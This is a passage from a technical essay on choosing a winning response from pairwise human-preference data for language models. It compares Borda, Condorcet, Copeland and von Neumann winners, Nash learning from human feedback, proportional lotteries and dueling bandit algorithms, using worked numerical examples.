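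With a few hundred labels per pair, a careful analyst would conclude only that B beats C and would treat the other two pairs as ties. The conflict then disappears. B has the only victory, so it is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. No option is a Condorcet winner, and any split of the weight between A and B is a von Neumann winner. If A does have a real majority of 51%, choosing B loses only two points of win rate in a direct comparison, which is a small loss.

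Many narrow margins don't affect which option wins. Zoghi and colleagues prove a regret bound for their Copeland algorithm that depends on the margins that decide the winner, not on the smallest margin in the matrix. In their matrix of 136 search rankers, the margin in the bound is about 38 times the smallest one. A developer can leave most near-ties among losing options unresolved.

### One judge's noise or a divided population

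If the percentages reflect noise, the wrong pick gives everyone a slightly worse response. But if people want different things, the pick determines whose preferences are met. Picking A gives 49% of people their last choice, while picking B gives nobody their last choice.

The matrix alone can't show how much utility is at stake. Suppose everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model and values response X above response Y by 0.41. X then wins 60% of comparisons. Now suppose instead that three quarters of people choose X 80% of the time, a utility gap of 1.39, and the remaining quarter choose it one time in a thousand, a gap of −6.9. X again wins 60% of comparisons, but the average gap is −0.69, so Y is the better response by total utility. Halpern and colleagues note that this ambiguity is unavoidable unless the chance of choosing a response is a linear function of the utility gap.

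Richer data can help in choosing between responses. Halpern and colleagues describe two responses, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities, and so favours equality, ranks the first higher. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to identify the response such a rule would choose, but under mild conditions two are, because they reveal how the types of annotator are distributed. How long people take to decide also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

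The matrix does allow one rough check. Anyone who ranks an option first prefers it to every rival, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its worst win rate. If everyone has a fixed ranking, the first-place shares add up to 100%, and the worst win rates must add up to at least that. In the cycle of three they are 45%, 10% and 40%, which makes 95%. No population of people with fixed rankings could have produced that matrix, so at least some of its judgments come from noise or from criteria that shifted between pairs. In the 51/49 example the worst win rates are 51%, 49% and 0, which add up to exactly 100% and so must equal the first-place shares. (Passing the check doesn't prove that people have fixed rankings.)

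When opinion is really divided, Borda tends to select a compromise. Halpern and colleagues say it rewards broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, and they repeat the classic objection that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer may want bland responses to contested political questions, but probably doesn't want bland short stories.

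### A fixed answer or a random one

Pásztor and colleagues compare fixed and random solutions on a population with three groups, which rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of people, A beats B with probability 0.65, B beats C with 0.75, and C beats A with 0.6.

The von Neumann winner draws A half the time, B 20% and C 30%. Borda picks B, which has an average win rate of 55% against the other two options and a worst win rate of 35%. Pásztor and colleagues propose a third answer, based on a game in which a leader commits to a response and a follower who has seen it replies with whatever beats it most often. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the result of the draw. Without penalties in the objective, the leader's best choice is the option with the highest worst win rate, which is A at 40%.

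This is the best rule for a developer who has to publish one fixed answer and wants the strongest guarantee. It picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. In a cycle, its choice can differ from the Borda winner, as it does here, and from the option with the most von Neumann weight, as it does in the cycle of three.

Pásztor and colleagues regard randomness as undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers. If a legal help service gives different advice to identical questions, it has a problem that win rates don't measure. The system can avoid some of this inconsistency by choosing at random once per user and keeping that choice, which doesn't weaken the guarantee over the population.

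### Winners that keep giving way to the next

Many teams replace their current system with whatever beats it. If preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without ties, each replacement moves up the order, and the process stops at the Condorcet winner after at most $K-1$ steps.

If a team keeps replacing its current option with one that beats it, a cycle can keep the process going forever. Suppose the team starts with option 1 of the cycle of three. Option 3 replaces it after winning 55% of comparisons, option 2 replaces option 3 after winning 60%, and option 1 replaces option 2 after winning 90%. After three successful tests, the team is back where it began. Testing each candidate against all earlier versions, not only the last, would expose the loop at the second step, because option 2 loses to option 1.

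The same loop can help a single user who asks for another answer. If the three groups above are equal in size, the user's favourite is A, and the system draws each answer independently from the von Neumann winner, the chance that A has appeared is 33% after one answer, 56% after two and 70% after three. In the scheme of Pásztor and colleagues, the follower writes each new answer to beat the previous one. The answers therefore go round the cycle, and the chance that A has appeared is 67% after two answers and 100% after three.

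They trained small language models in this way. The follower's revision beat the leader's first answer in 60.5% of comparisons, according to a preference model, but required generating one more response. The follower also improved the output of models it had not trained with. This is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that the models were moving around a cycle, because ordinary revision would produce the same result.

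### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program can find the von Neumann winner among a short list of responses, but a language model can produce far too many responses for this method. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model towards the von Neumann winner. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

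Training uses a preference model, like the one Hosseini and colleagues used, that estimates the probability that one response beats another without scoring either separately. The language model and an opponent, usually some version of the same model, each write a response. The language model's reward is the estimated probability that its response wins, and the update makes responses that tend to win more likely. The opponent changes as the model does. Training can settle only at a model that no opponent beats more than half the time, which is the von Neumann condition.

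Developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues write the objective as the win rate minus $\tau$ times the model's divergence from the starting model, with the same penalty for the opponent. The game then has a single equilibrium $\pi$, which satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \text{ beats } \pi)/\tau\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $P(y \text{ beats } \pi)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats one drawn from $\pi$.

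The penalty changes the result more than one might expect. Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C from the 51/49 example equally often.

| $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a strong penalty, the model still produces C now and then, so B's advantage over C counts and B comes out slightly ahead of A, as it does under Borda. With a weak penalty, the model produces only A. When Pásztor and colleagues tested these three strengths, the weak penalty of 0.001 gave the best results, so the case to worry about is the model collapsing onto an output that only a narrow majority prefers.

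The main argument for Nash learning is that a preference model can represent cycles, which a single score cannot. Pásztor and colleagues add that the equilibrium doesn't depend on which pairs annotators compared, whereas a fitted reward model can rank any option in a cycle first, depending on the comparisons. That independence holds when the preferences are known, but in practice the preference model has to predict the preferences for unlabeled pairs, and its predictions may be poor.

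Another argument for the von Neumann winner is its worst-case guarantee on average utility. Halpern and colleagues report that this guarantee still holds under the penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the benchmark is the best policy that moves no further from that model than the winner does.

The experiments offer encouraging but limited evidence for Nash learning. Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 prompts, once with a standard method based on scalar rewards and once with Nash learning. They compared outputs using a preference model estimated from the same dataset, the kind of signal Nash learning optimises. The Nash-trained model won 72% of comparisons with the original model, while the reward-trained model won 59%. In direct comparisons, the Nash-trained model beat the reward-trained one 61% of the time. As with Best-of-Nash, much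 of this advantage may come from how the preferences were modelled rather than from the equilibrium.

### Groups that get nothing

Kim and colleagues turn their complaint about bare majorities that take everything into two requirements.

Their proportionality requirement is that an option's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The von Neumann winner fails this in the 51/49 example, where 49% rank B first but B has probability 0. Borda fails too, since A has probability 0 although 51% rank it first. The second requirement limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches 1 only when the group includes everyone. Both rules fail this requirement too, because a group can make its favourite certain to win even when others disagree.

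Kim and colleagues propose working out from the matrix which first-place shares are possible and choosing a lottery close to them. In the 51/49 example only one set of shares is possible, so the lottery would draw A 51% of the time and B 49%. This lottery wins 49.5% of its comparisons with A, which costs half a point of worst-case win rate. The cost is larger for unequal groups. If a share $w$ of people always prefers one of two options and the rest always prefer the other, the proportional lottery wins

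$$\frac{w}{2} + (1-w)^2$$

of its comparisons with the majority's option. The lowest value is 43.75%, at $w = 0.75$.

Drawing answers in proportion to each group's size represents the minority, but fewer users get the answer they prefer than if the system always gives the majority's answer. With a 75/25 split, a user gets their preferred answer with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ under the lottery, compared with 75% under the majority rule. The minority gains, but the majority loses more in total, because the draw doesn't depend on which group the user belongs to. A developer can defend the lottery as fair, or as a way to keep minority views in circulation, but not as a way to please more people. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the lottery gradually towards the Condorcet winner, so whoever chooses the setting makes the decision about fairness.

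### Offering several responses

If users can see several responses and choose among them, the system may not have to pick a single winner. In the 51/49 example, showing both A and B gives everyone their favourite.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies the win rate a system can guarantee by showing the user $k$ responses. The system wins if the user likes at least one of them as much as a rival's single response. Drawing more responses from the von Neumann winner may not help. When there is a Condorcet winner, all $k$ draws are the same response, so in the 51/49 example the system beats B 51% of the time whether it shows one copy of A or a hundred. Cai and Zheng prove that, in general, drawing extra samples from a model trained by Nash learning without a penalty can guarantee a win rate only slightly above one half.

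For any population, a different lottery guarantees a much higher win rate, at least $k/(k+1)$ when the system draws $k$ responses from it independently. That is two thirds for two responses and 90% for nine.

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each submits a lottery, the system draws one response from each, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone submits the same lottery. By symmetry, each player then wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No player can do better by switching, so no rival response beats all $k$ draws from that lottery more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

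If users find all responses equally good and choose at random, they pick a rival response with probability $1/(k+1)$, whichever $k$ responses the system shows alongside it. No method can therefore guarantee a lower probability.

When the system draws two responses in the 51/49 example, the equilibrium lottery gives A a probability of 50.5% and B 49.5%. The system misses a user's favourite only when both draws are the other option, and it wins at least 87.5% of the time against any rival. The proportional lottery of 51% and 49%, which looked like a poor choice for a single answer, does almost as well with two, at 87.3%.

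The gain depends on users seeing the alternatives. A lottery designed for $k$ responses guarantees only $1/(k+1)$ if the system shows one, which for $k = 2$ is a third, below the half that the von Neumann winner guarantees. Reading several long answers also takes effort. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could choose for the user based on past interactions, but then the guarantee depends on how well that model predicts the user's preferences. Training is also harder. For two players, there are self-play algorithms whose final model provably approaches the equilibrium, but there is no general proof that such training converges for more players.

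Halpern and colleagues describe related approaches, such as training several models for different parts of the population and matching each user to one of them. They warn that personalising too closely can reinforce the views people already have.

### Learning algorithms that look for a missing winner

So far the matrix was known or estimated in advance. A dueling bandit algorithm has to learn it from comparisons, so its choice of target matters from the start. Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) assumes a Condorcet winner and looks for an option that, under optimistic estimates from the data so far, could still beat every other. Zoghi and colleagues ran it on five search rankers selected so that none beat all the others, simulating each comparison from the measured win probabilities. RUCB's regret, measured against the Copeland winner, grew linearly because it kept making comparisons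 that added regret. Their own Copeland algorithm learned to avoid such comparisons, and its regret has a bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. In another test, where a Condorcet winner did exist, their algorithm still did slightly better than RUCB, so targeting the Copeland winner did not hurt performance there.

Borda is another safe target, since a Borda winner always exists, but Akash and colleagues report that it is slower to learn when preferences change arbitrarily over time. Over $T$ rounds with $K$ options, regret for a fixed Condorcet target can be held to order $\sqrt{KT}$, while no algorithm can do better than order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for Borda. With ten options and a million rounds, these are about 3,200 and 21,500, ignoring constants. Borda is slower because the algorithm has to learn how each option does against all opponents, including bad ones,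 and every such comparison adds to the regret. The two figures measure different losses, so they don't show which algorithm leaves users better off.

### From situation to winner

The rows are in order of priority, so a developer can stop at the first one that fits.

| Situation | What to choose |
|---|---|
| Users can see several responses | A varied set that covers the main groups, not repeated draws from the von Neumann winner |
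| The majorities that separate the candidates are too narrow to detect | The Borda winner, after merging near-copies in the pool |
| One option detectably beats all others and also has the best average | That option, which wins under all four definitions |
| One option detectably beats all others, but a rival has a better average | The Condorcet winner if the majority should decide; the Borda winner if a compromise matters more |
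| The population is divided, and each group should get its share | A lottery in proportion to first choices, as far as the data reveal them |
| The best options form a cycle, and answers may vary between users | The von Neumann winner |
| The best options form a cycle, and there must be one fixed answer | The option with the highest worst win rate |
| An algorithm has to learn the matrix as it goes, and a Condorcet winner may not exist | A Copeland, Borda or von Neumann target |
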